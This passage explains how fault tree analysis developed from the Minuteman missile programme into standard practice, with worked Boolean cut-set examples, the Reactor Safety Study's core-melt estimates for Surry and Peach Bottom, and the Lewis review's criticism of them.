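# How fault tree analysis became standard in nuclear and aerospace safety

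## How a fault tree is built and solved

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding the ways a particular system failure could happen and estimating how likely it is. The analyst starts from the failure, called the top event, such as a burst tank or a reactor cooling spray that does not come on, and works backward to the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. The analyst draws these in a logic diagram, the fault tree, with the top event at the top and the basic events at the bottom. Basic events are faults that the analyst gives a probability and does not break down further. The analyst uses their probabilities to calculate the probability of the top event. The method began in a US missile programme in the early 1960s and later became standard in nuclear power and aerospace, though engineers in both fields argued for years about how far to trust the calculated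 probabilities.

### From missiles to reactors

Crews launched the Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile by remote electronic command, and the US Air Force needed to know whether faults in the launch control system could fire one by accident. Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits the method to H. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, with A. Mearns, and dates it to about 1961. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* also gives 1961. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet on aircraft design, gives 1962, the year Bell completed its safety study of the launch system.

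Part of that study survives as a reprint in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which dates from 1963. Bell's engineers explained their idea with a domestic hot-water tank. The tank bursts (event F) if the relief valve fails to act (A) while the gas flame stays on. The flame stays on if the temperature sensor fails to trigger the controller (B), if the controller fails to work the gas valve (C), or if the gas valve fails to close (D). In Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false, a dot stands for "and" and a plus sign for "or":

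F = A · (B + C + D)

Bell added a practical remark. A burst is more likely if the relief valve has failed first, because a working valve would flood the basement and warn the householder in time to shut off the heat. How long a fault goes unnoticed therefore matters as well as how often it occurs, and this was the part of the mathematics that Boeing developed for a missile that stood on alert for years. Suppose two faults occur at random, at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂, and last for times τ₁ and τ₂ before someone corrects them. If the rates are low, the two faults come to exist together at a rate of

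λ₁ · λ₂ · (τ₁ + τ₂)

Boeing told its fellow contractors to assume that a fault lasted 48 hours if normal maintenance would detect and repair it. If no monitor would reveal the fault, they had to use the whole interval between maintenance visits. The plan aimed to calculate the probability of an accidental or faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend changes.

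According to Ericson, Dave Haasl of Boeing recognised the method's wider value in 1963, and Boeing applied it to the entire Minuteman system from 1964. The first technical papers appeared at a conference in Seattle in June 1965, and Boeing began using fault trees on commercial aircraft in about 1966. Reactor engineers borrowed the method from aerospace. Douglas United Nuclear, which operated the large reactors at Hanford for the Atomic Energy Commission, adapted it to those plants.

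For some years people learned the technique mainly from one another. In 1975 Haasl, Norman Roberts of the University of Washington and staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began teaching a short course on it, which more than 200 NRC employees and contractors took. Much of the course material existed nowhere else in writing. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the NRC published as NUREG-0492, turned it into a textbook. The book also followed the advice of the Lewis report, a 1978 independent review that had urged the NRC to use such methods more widely. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's updated version, describes the 1981 book as the leading technical source on how to perform the analysis.

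### Drawing the tree

The analyst starts by choosing a top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that an event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. Their examples include the crash of an airliner, a car that does not start when the driver turns the key, and "no spray when demanded" from a reactor's containment spray system. The wording has to specify both what the fault is and when it occurs, because a closed switch may be normal at one moment and dangerous a minute later.

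The analyst also has to draw a boundary around the system, and this choice can make the final number wrong. Suppose the events inside the boundary have probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, and ignored events just outside it about 1 in 10,000. Duplicating the equipment inside lowers the calculated figure to 1 in 1,000,000. The ignored events are now the most likely cause of failure, and the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the analyst believes. Vesely and colleagues say a reliability figure such as 10⁻¹⁶ means only that the system will fail in some way the analyst did not consider.

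The analyst then searches for causes in small steps, looking at each step for an event's immediate causes rather than its ultimate ones. Suppose a unit D passes a signal to a unit E, and D needs a signal from either B or C. The top event is "no signal to E", and its immediate cause is "no output from D". The next step has two branches: D has an input but gives no output, or D has no input. Going straight to "no input to D" would miss the first branch, in which D itself is broken. The second branch requires that B and C both give no output.

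For every fault the analyst then considers whether it could consist of a component failure. If it could, there are three possibilities to look for:

- A primary fault occurs under conditions for which the component is qualified, as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure.
- A secondary fault occurs under conditions beyond that qualification, as when a sound tank bursts because the pressure is too high.
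- In a command fault the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, because something upstream gave it a wrong signal.

If a fault, such as a pump that keeps running, could not consist of a component failure, the analyst treats it as a state of the system and looks for the smallest set of immediate causes that is necessary and sufficient to produce it.

Gates show how events lower in the tree lead to those above them. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues stress that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output rather than true causes of it. For example, "valve closed through human error" is one way of being "valve closed". Under an AND gate, the inputs together do cause the output. An INHIBIT gate is a variant of the AND gate, used when one fault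 leads to another only under a stated condition.

Under the "No Miracles" rule, the analyst may not assume that an unexpected failure elsewhere will happen to block an accident. Under another rule, the analyst must define all the inputs to a gate before analysing any one of them.

Analysts extend each branch only to the level for which they have failure data. There is no point in dividing a relay into its springs and contacts if failure records exist only for whole relays. The finished tree covers only the faults that the analyst thought credible and that bear on its one top event.

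### Reducing the tree to cut sets

A large tree may contain the same basic event in several places, so the analyst cannot simply work up the page multiplying and adding probabilities. The tree first has to become an equation. Take a top event T that requires two intermediate faults together. One occurs if A, B or C occurs. The other occurs if C occurs, or if A and B both do:

T = (A + B + C) · (C + A · B)

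Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = A·C + A·A·B + B·C + B·A·B + C·C + C·A·B

Two laws of Boolean algebra shorten this. An event combined with itself is just that event, so C·C = C and A·A·B = A·B. And if C alone is enough, then C together with anything else adds nothing, so C absorbs A·C, B·C and C·A·B. What remains is

T = C + A·B

C and A·B are the minimal cut sets of the tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This equation describes a water supply with one valve and two parallel pumps. The flow stops if the valve fails closed (C) or both pumps fail to run (A·B).

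Skipping the reduction can give the wrong probability. Suppose each of the three failures has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two brackets as if they were independent gives about 0.003 × 0.001, or 3 in 1,000,000. The right answer is about 1 in 1,000, because the valve failure appears in both brackets and can satisfy both at once. Boeing had proved in its Minuteman plan that the unreduced calculation always comes out too low when branches that share a fault meet at an AND gate.

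With the cut sets in hand, the probabilities are easy. If the members of a cut set fail independently, its probability is the product of theirs:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For the top event, which occurs if any cut set does, the exact formula for two cut sets M₁ and M₂ is

P(M₁ or M₂) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) − P(M₁ and M₂)

When both are rare, the last term is tiny and the analyst can drop it. The top event's probability is then roughly the sum of the cut sets' probabilities. Vesely and colleagues put the error of this "rare event approximation" at about 10% or less when each probability is below 0.1, and any error is an overestimate. With many cut sets, the sum has to be small too. Twenty of them at 0.09 each would add up to 1.8, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

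### The pressure tank

In their course, Vesely and colleagues used the example of a tank that a motor-driven pump fills in 60 seconds. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a switch (S1). When the tank is full, a pressure switch (S) opens and cuts the current to the coil of a relay (K2), whose contacts then open and stop the pump. As a backup, a timer relay (R) opens after 60 seconds of continuous pumping and shuts the system down through another relay (K1). The tank has an outlet valve but no pressure relief valve.

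The top event is "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping". Either the tank itself is defective (T), or the pump runs for more than 60 seconds and overfills it. The analysis assumes that overfilling always bursts the tank, since it would take a miracle to survive. The pump overruns if K2's contacts stay closed, and there are two ways for that to happen. The contacts may jam or weld shut, which is a primary failure of K2. Or K2 may be obeying a wrong command, because current is still reaching its coil. For that the pressure switch has to stay closed and its supply of current has to continue, the latter because S1, K1 or R has failed to open. The equation for the top event E is

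E = T + K2 + S · (S1 + K1 + R)

Multiplying this out gives five minimal cut sets. The assumed failure probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tank (5 in a million), 3 × 10⁻⁵ for each of K1, K2 and S1, and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for each of S and R.

| Minimal cut set | What fails | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | Pump relay | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| T | Tank | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| S · R | Pressure switch and timer relay | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | under 0.1% |
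| S · K1 | Pressure switch and relay K1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |
| S · S1 | Pressure switch and starting switch | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |

The sum is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 29,000. (The book prints 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, a small slip.)

One relay, K2, accounts for six-sevenths of the risk. That finding is more reliable than the total. If all six failure probabilities were ten times too low, the total would also be about ten times too low, but K2's share would still be about 85%. The tank would become the largest contributor only if K2 were at least six times more reliable, relative to the tank, than assumed. An engineer who doubts the figure of "1 in 29,000" can therefore still see where to spend money. Backing up K2 with a second, independent relay would cut the calculated total to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas a better timer would hardly change it.

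Some of the most useful results needed no numbers. The list of cut sets alone shows that a single relay failure can burst the tank. Vesely and colleagues thought it a worse flaw that the backup monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would replace the timer with a relief valve. Their students' most common mistake was to jump directly from the rupture to the pressure switch, which left out relay K2 and with it 86% of the calculated risk.

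### Failures with a shared cause

The weakest step in the calculation is the multiplication at the AND gates, because it assumes that the components fail independently. If either of two pumps can do the job, and each fails independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in 1,000,000 demands. But if 10% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. A third pump would not help much if the same cause disabled it too.

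Common-cause failure is the failure of several components for one shared reason. It can make the calculated risk much too low at an AND gate, where analysts multiply the input probabilities as if the failures were independent. This matters because AND gates represent backup equipment. At an OR gate, analysts add the probabilities, which never understates the risk, even when the inputs are not independent.

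A fault tree can deal with a shared cause that the analyst knows about. If both pumps, A and B, depend on one power supply, W, then W goes into the tree under each of them, and the algebra brings it out as a single failure:

(A + W) · (B + W) = W + A·B

Shared causes are harder to handle when nobody has thought of them or can assign them a probability. The analyst then has to estimate what fraction of failures will be shared, often from little evidence. In the pressure tank example, if one in ten failures of the pressure switch also took out the timer relay, the probability of the S · R cut set would rise from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1 × 10⁻⁵. The cut set would go from a negligible contributor to more than a fifth of the total, ahead of the tank. K2 would still rank first, but the case for leaving the timer alone would be weaker.

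### Event trees and FMEA

A fault tree works backward from an effect to its causes, while two related methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and event trees, work forward from causes to effects. In FMEA, analysts take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail and work out what each failure would do to the system. FMEA is good at finding single failures that are dangerous by themselves, but it soon becomes impractical for multiple failures because there are too many combinations. An event tree starts from one initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails, until every path ends in an outcome. Each branch needs a probability, which can come from a fault tree whose top event is the failure of that safety system. Event trees and fault trees together usually form the core of a probabilistic risk assessment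 (PRA), an analysis of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined them in this way to estimate the risk of reactor accidents.

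## How the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could estimate how much harm a reactor accident might do but not how likely one was. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the harm in 1957 for Congress, which was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Its report, WASH-740, assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, then failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC polled experts on the probability of an accident and settled on about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Some experts refused to name a figure because they feared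 that any number would encourage the belief that the probability could be calculated (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

General Electric had already tried. It ran the AEC's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which the AEC's safety committee considered the least safe of all its reactors. The committee wanted to keep the public at a distance of

d = 0.01 × √P

where d is in miles and P is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed 5 miles, and some of the circles ran past the edge of the Hanford site. The committee therefore looked for some other assurance. In 1953 General Electric's director of statistics at Hanford proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the probability of each link, and combine them. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures this way.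 Its staff could not think of all the paths to failure, and their failure records did not suit the calculation. Bartel adds that the statisticians did not know the reactors and the engineers did not know statistics.

Brookhaven began an update of WASH-740 in 1964. Power reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC also wanted probabilities. Planning Research Corporation had little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, which allowed for two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. (Bartel once prints the lower figure as 10⁻⁶, but the accompanying comparison to 700,000 times the age of the universe requires 10⁻¹⁶.) The AEC's staff thought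 the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

### The commission

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska and a critic of the AEC, asked to see the unpublished update to WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study. It came under more pressure in 1971, when a federal court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The new Environmental Protection Agency also wanted more than expert judgement behind the AEC's claim that the worst accidents were too improbable to include. Some of the AEC's leaders also expected good publicity from the study, and its general manager thought the new report would make people forget WASH-740.

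The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in March 1972. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned that the results would lack precision. One commissioner resisted any estimate of consequences until May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough probability of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health. Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes that figure as "more judgment than method", because Rasmussen had done little fault tree work by then. The commissioners thus approved the full study believing they knew roughly what it would find.

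Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission managed the day-to-day work on the *Reactor Safety Study*. It took 60 people and various consultants three years and cost about $4 million. Boeing supplied some of the fault tree analysts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over as regulator in January 1975 and published the final version that October. The study covers two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1, in Virginia, was a 788-megawatt pressurised water reactor, a type in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Peach Bottom Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a 1,065-megawatt boiling water reactor. They were the largest of their types about to start up, and Rasmussen's team applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

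### From a starting fault to a core melt

The Reactor Safety Study team had planned to use fault trees throughout. Fault trees worked well for analyzing how one safety system could fail, but an accident involves several systems that affect one another, and the team found them a poor way to lay out the possible sequences of events. For that it turned to event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees business analysts used to follow the possible outcomes of a choice.

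The team started each tree with either a break in the reactor's cooling pipes, in a given size range, or a "transient", meaning any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. Even after a shutdown, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and can melt it unless something carries the heat away.

The team next listed the systems that would affect what happened after the fault, in the order they came into play. In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and four things may then work or fail: the electric power, the emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment. Four branch points with two outcomes each make 2⁴ = 16 sequences. Only seven of these can happen, because none of the other three systems can work without power, and if the emergency cooling fails, the molten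 core will eventually breach the containment.

This pruning saved labour, but it could also greatly raise the calculated risk because it replaced a product of several small probabilities with a single larger one, as with two pumps that share a power supply.

For most of the systems on the event trees, the team then drew a fault tree with that system's failure as the top event. A system sometimes needed more than one tree, since emergency cooling, for example, might be more likely to fail if the containment sprays had already failed. The yearly frequency of a sequence was then

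f(sequence) = f(starting fault) × P(first system fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed) × …

The team could omit systems that worked from the calculation, because their probability of working was close to 1. Most failure probabilities for whole systems were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The team assumed that a system either worked fully or failed, and that the core either melted completely or did not melt.

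The fault trees needed failure rates for pumps, valves and switches, and for human errors. US commercial reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, so the team drew mainly on records from other industries, including fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. The team expressed each rate as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This made the true rate as likely to be more than three times the central value as less than a third of it. Most of the distributions ranged from a third of the central value to three times it, or from a tenth to ten times, and a few were wider. A computer picked a random value from each distribution, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this many times to get a spread of answers.

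A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls its mean above its median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If 90% of the distribution lies within a factor of 10 of the median, σ is about 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. When analysts add several such quantities, the median of the total is therefore higher than the sum of the medians.

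The Reactor Safety Study argued that a study of risk could tolerate errors of a factor of 10 or more, although estimates that rough would be useless to an engineer choosing between two pumps. The team had enough operating records to check its predictions for two whole systems, and both were within about a factor of 2 of the recorded values. This is fair support for the fault trees of single systems, but much weaker support for sequences of several failures, which nobody had observed.

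Some inputs rested on little evidence. For one size of earthquake, the team put the chance of damage to a single safety system at 1 in 1,000. Two systems would then fail together once in a million such earthquakes if their failures were independent, and once in 1,000 if they always failed together. Lacking a better basis, the team took the geometric mean, 3 × 10⁻⁵, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way. The choice hardly affected the total core melt estimate, because earthquakes contributed only about 10⁻⁷ core melts per reactor-year, and assuming complete dependence would have raised that only severalfold.

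The last step was to add up the probabilities of the accident sequences. About 1,000 sequences ended in a core melt, and the team grouped them by how much radioactivity would escape. A few sequences accounted for most of the probability in each group.

### A small leak, and what else could melt the core at Surry

The largest single contributor at Surry began with a hole between half an inch and 2 inches across in the reactor's cooling system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the frequency of such a leak as 10⁻³ per reactor-year and that of the whole sequence as 9 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that the emergency cooling would fail to inject water must therefore have been about 9 in 1,000:

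10⁻³ × (9 × 10⁻³) = 9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

This accident would happen about once in 110,000 reactor-years. The core would melt, but the equipment that protects the containment would still work, so the molten fuel would most likely melt through the concrete floor and into the ground, where the soil would trap most of the radioactivity.

In another sequence, the injection works but the system that should then recirculate the water fails, which added 6 × 10⁻⁶. All sequences that began with a small leak totaled 2 × 10⁻⁵. This total was uncertain by about a factor of 3, mainly because of uncertainty in the frequency of the leak.

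| Starting fault at Surry | Frequency per reactor-year | Resulting core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, ½ to 2 inches | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pipe break, 2 to 6 inches | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss of power from the grid | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure of two check valves | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pipe break, over 6 inches | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

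These add up to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The team got a total of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for Surry, partly because it included other transients and partly because it added whole distributions instead of medians.

Losing grid power made the backup pumps more likely to fail, and this hidden dependence raised the estimated risk. Grid power failed about once in five years. The pumps, which supplied water to carry away the decay heat, failed on 4 in 100,000 demands when grid power was available and 15 in 100,000 when it was not. Without grid power, some of the pumps needed a diesel generator, and Surry's two reactors shared one of the generators. The operators also had a 1 in 5 chance of not getting grid power back within about an hour. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 gives a chance of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year for this sequence of failures.

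### The check valves

A check valve lets water flow in only one direction. At Surry, pairs of check valves separated the reactor's cooling system, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency cooling system with pipes designed for 600. If both valves in a pair failed, the low-pressure pipes would almost certainly burst in a building outside the containment. The reactor would lose both its water and part of its emergency cooling, and radioactivity could escape through the broken pipes, bypassing the containment.

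Operators could not detect that one valve had failed, so it could stay failed for years until the second one failed too. Bell's engineers had pointed out the same weakness in the relief valve of a hot-water tank. The team estimated that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

Failure of the check valves accounted for only about 7% of Surry's total chance of a core melt, but about half the probability of a group of accidents in which 70% of the core's iodine would escape, compared with 0.002% in the most common kind of core melt. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, 1977), a report for the electricity industry's research institute, reanalysed the 1974 draft of the study. It found that this group of accidents accounted for between two-thirds and 86% of the harm from Surry-type accidents, depending on the kind of harm,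 and called the check-valve failure the most influential sequence.

They also found that the study's yearly figure was too low for an older plant. If nobody can detect the first failure, the chance that both valves have failed grows roughly with the square of time:

F(t) ≈ a · t²

Rasmussen's team had calculated this probability over a five-year period and divided by five, which gives an average of 5a per year. Over 40 years, the average is 40a per year, eight times as much. For the plant's whole life, Erdmann and colleagues preferred a compromise value more than four times the study's figure.

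The Reactor Safety Study then compared designs that the NRC had since listed as acceptable. It estimated that three check valves in a row would fail in this way 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, and that two valves with a yearly leak test would do so 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ times a year, or about 80 times less often. The NRC's list alone gave designers no reason to prefer the tested pair. Both estimates depend on the same uncertain valve data, but that uncertainty is unlikely to account for such a wide gap. The method was most useful for comparisons of this kind.

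### The results

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the chance of a core melt in the average reactor as 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. This combines 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the pressurised water reactor with 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the boiling water reactor. For 100 reactors, it means a 1 in 200 chance each year. The study team thought the true figure would almost certainly not exceed 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,300. Its graphs of fatal accidents give an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities and a factor of 4 either way for the number of deaths. A factor of 5 applied to the core-melt figure would give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

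There was too little operating experience to test the estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. The team pointed to almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public. But if the true chance of a core melt had been ten times higher, at 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, there would still have been a better than one in three chance of no core melts in that time.

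The total excludes sabotage and fire. The team left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate the probability. Before a large cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, it had judged fires unimportant without calculating their risk. A quick analysis of that fire suggested that fires would cause about 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, a fifth of the total from all other causes. The team decided that this fell within its existing margin of error and left the total unchanged.

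The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most core melts would cause no early deaths, meaning deaths within about a year. About 1 in 170 would cause more than 10, and 1 in 500 more than 100. The worst cases required a very large release, bad weather and a wind blowing towards a crowded area, all at once. The largest accident in the study would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of 1 in a billion per reactor-year. WASH-740's death toll was similar, at 3,400, so the main change was in the estimated probability.

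The best-known figure was the risk to an individual. The team estimated an average of 0.003 early deaths a year from 100 reactors and divided it among the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of one. The result was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor accidents and 1 in 2 million for lightning. It also compared reactors with other disasters:

| Cause | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
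|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Hurricanes | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquakes | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorites | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

Both comparisons count only early deaths. The team also expected an average of 0.07 cancer deaths a year for about 30 years after an accident. That comes to about 2 eventual deaths for each year the 100 reactors run, several hundred times the number of early deaths. Critics soon objected to comparing long records of air crashes and hurricanes with calculations about accidents that had never happened.

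### Small faults and large ones

The figure of 1 in 20,000 was 50 times higher than the 1 in a million that nuclear engineers had often quoted, and that Rasmussen himself had offered in 1973. The difference came largely from accidents that regulators had paid less attention to. Licensing rules centred on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe and required designers to provide enough backup equipment to cope with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains that conventional analyses did not consider what would happen if the safety systems failed completely. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each a probability.

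On that basis, large breaks accounted for only about 5% of the estimated core melts at Surry, because small leaks were ten times as frequent and the high-pressure pumps needed for them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps for large breaks. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks of any size added little to the estimated risk. The reactor had to shut down about ten times a year, and the systems for removing the decay heat failed about 1.6 times in a million demands, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. Failure to shut the reactor down quickly added about 10⁻⁵. As with relay K2 in the pressure tank, the ranking of causes is more reliable than the total.

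Human error also contributed. After a large break at Surry, an operator had to realign the valves by hand so that the emergency cooling could recirculate water, and human error made up much of the chance that this would fail. Errors, testing and maintenance were important in about half of the safety systems the team analysed. Erdmann and colleagues, however, concluded from the draft that hardware failures dominated the overall risk, with human error second. Their figures may explain the difference. Halving the rate of human error at Surry would have cut the most common kind of core melt by more than a fifth, but the large releases that included the check-valve accident by only about 2 or 3%.

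## The criticism of the Reactor Safety Study and the adoption of its method

The Reactor Safety Study came out in draft in August 1974, and about 90 organisations and individuals sent in some 1,800 pages of comments. The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) lists what Rasmussen's team changed in response. The estimated average number of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used a wrong figure for how fast weathering removes radioactive caesium. The estimated area of land people would have to leave rose tenfold. The estimated chance of a core melt hardly changed, and the team kept its conclusion that reactor risks were small compared with other risks.

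In March 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, told the NRC of a "widespread belief" that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the whole study. The group included past critics and defenders of the study.

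Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They were much more critical of the study's numbers. The reviewers were certain that its margin of error, a factor of 5, was too small, but could not say by how much. The study team had raised its estimate of the core-melt probability by giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident and by often choosing cautious values, as regulators do. Its weak treatment of common-cause failure had lowered the estimate, as would any accidents it had missed. The reviewers saw no way to weigh these errors against each other, so they could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. They also called the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, a poor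 description of the study.

Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, wrote in a footnote that he doubted anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by experience. That limit was still weak in 1978, because several hundred reactor-years without a core melt could not rule out a rate 20 times the study's estimate.

### Three control rods

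The reviewers' main mathematical objection concerned the "square-root bounding model", which the team used when it could not calculate a common-cause failure directly. One example was the chance that three adjacent control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to enter the core and stop the chain reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods always fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

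(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

The team's other model assumed that in 1% of the cases in which one rod fails, they all do:

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

The two answers differ by a factor of a million. The team took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the true value lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. Their arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the logarithmic midpoint.

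The usual way to combine rival models is to weight each model's answer, P(M), by the probability Q(M) that the model is right:

P = Σ P(M) · Q(M)

If these are the only two models, the analyst must be 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently to get 10⁻⁹, and nobody had grounds for such confidence. The reviewers would have preferred the team to give upper and lower bounds and carry them through the rest of the calculation.

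They thought a later analysis by the NRC's staff was much better. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, the whole rapid shutdown system had turned out not to work. Its new relays could not spring open, because their plastic coating had not cured properly. One such failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year. With monthly tests, a fault would last two weeks on average before someone found it, so the chance that the system would be out of action when needed was

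1.5 × 10⁻³ × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

This was four to five times the study's figure. Failure to shut down quickly had contributed about 10⁻⁵ of Peach Bottom's estimated 3 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, so the correction would roughly double that total, a far smaller change than the factor of 500 in the rod calculation. On most points other than the square-root model, each side could only assert that the other was wrong. The reviewers said the model had caused so much argument because it was mathematically well defined, not because the study's conclusions depended on it more than on anything else.

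Some of the statistical errors made reactors look more dangerous. For example, the team sorted accidents by the size of the radioactive release, then added to each group 10% of the probability of the groups next to it. The reviewers called this "plain wrong". They were less concerned that the team fitted log-normal curves to almost all its data, because they thought this was unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of 2 or 3.

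### Accidents the trees might have missed

No event tree or fault tree can include everything. Lewis and colleagues therefore asked whether the study had missed any accident that would double the total risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since publication. Some reviewers concluded that missing accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" about whether a large omission would still be found.

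Rasmussen's team had defended its fault trees by publishing 50 comparisons in which the predicted and observed failure rates agreed within a factor of 4. The reviewers pointed out that the comparisons covered simple devices such as meters and switches, in which a single component of known reliability determined the result. Such comparisons provide little evidence of whether a fault tree can predict how a complex system fails.

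Common-cause failure made the problem of completeness worse. The team had looked for shared causes mainly within the accident sequences it had already selected as important. But an analyst may have discarded a sequence because it seemed to need several independent failures, and a shared cause can make that sequence likely. The reviewers thought the best protection was to deal with the causes themselves, most of which were known. They listed fires, earthquakes, floods, tsunamis and human error among them.

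The clearest example was the fire at Browns Ferry on 22 March 1975. Human error started the fire, which burned for seven hours. According to Bartel, it damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The plant had not followed the rules for separating the cables of backup systems, so a single fire disabled equipment that was supposed to be independent. The operators needed relief valves to keep the reactor's pressure low enough for their pumps to add water. Seven of the eleven valves failed early on, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. That left one small pump, intended for driving the control rods, which could not have supplied enough water for long, but the staff repaired the valves in time.

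Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Part of the calculation concerned the last four valves, which would have been a greater loss earlier, when the water was boiling away faster. The team assumed that they could have failed at any time, at a constant rate, and took the observed 5.5 hours as the average:

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − e^(−t/5.5)

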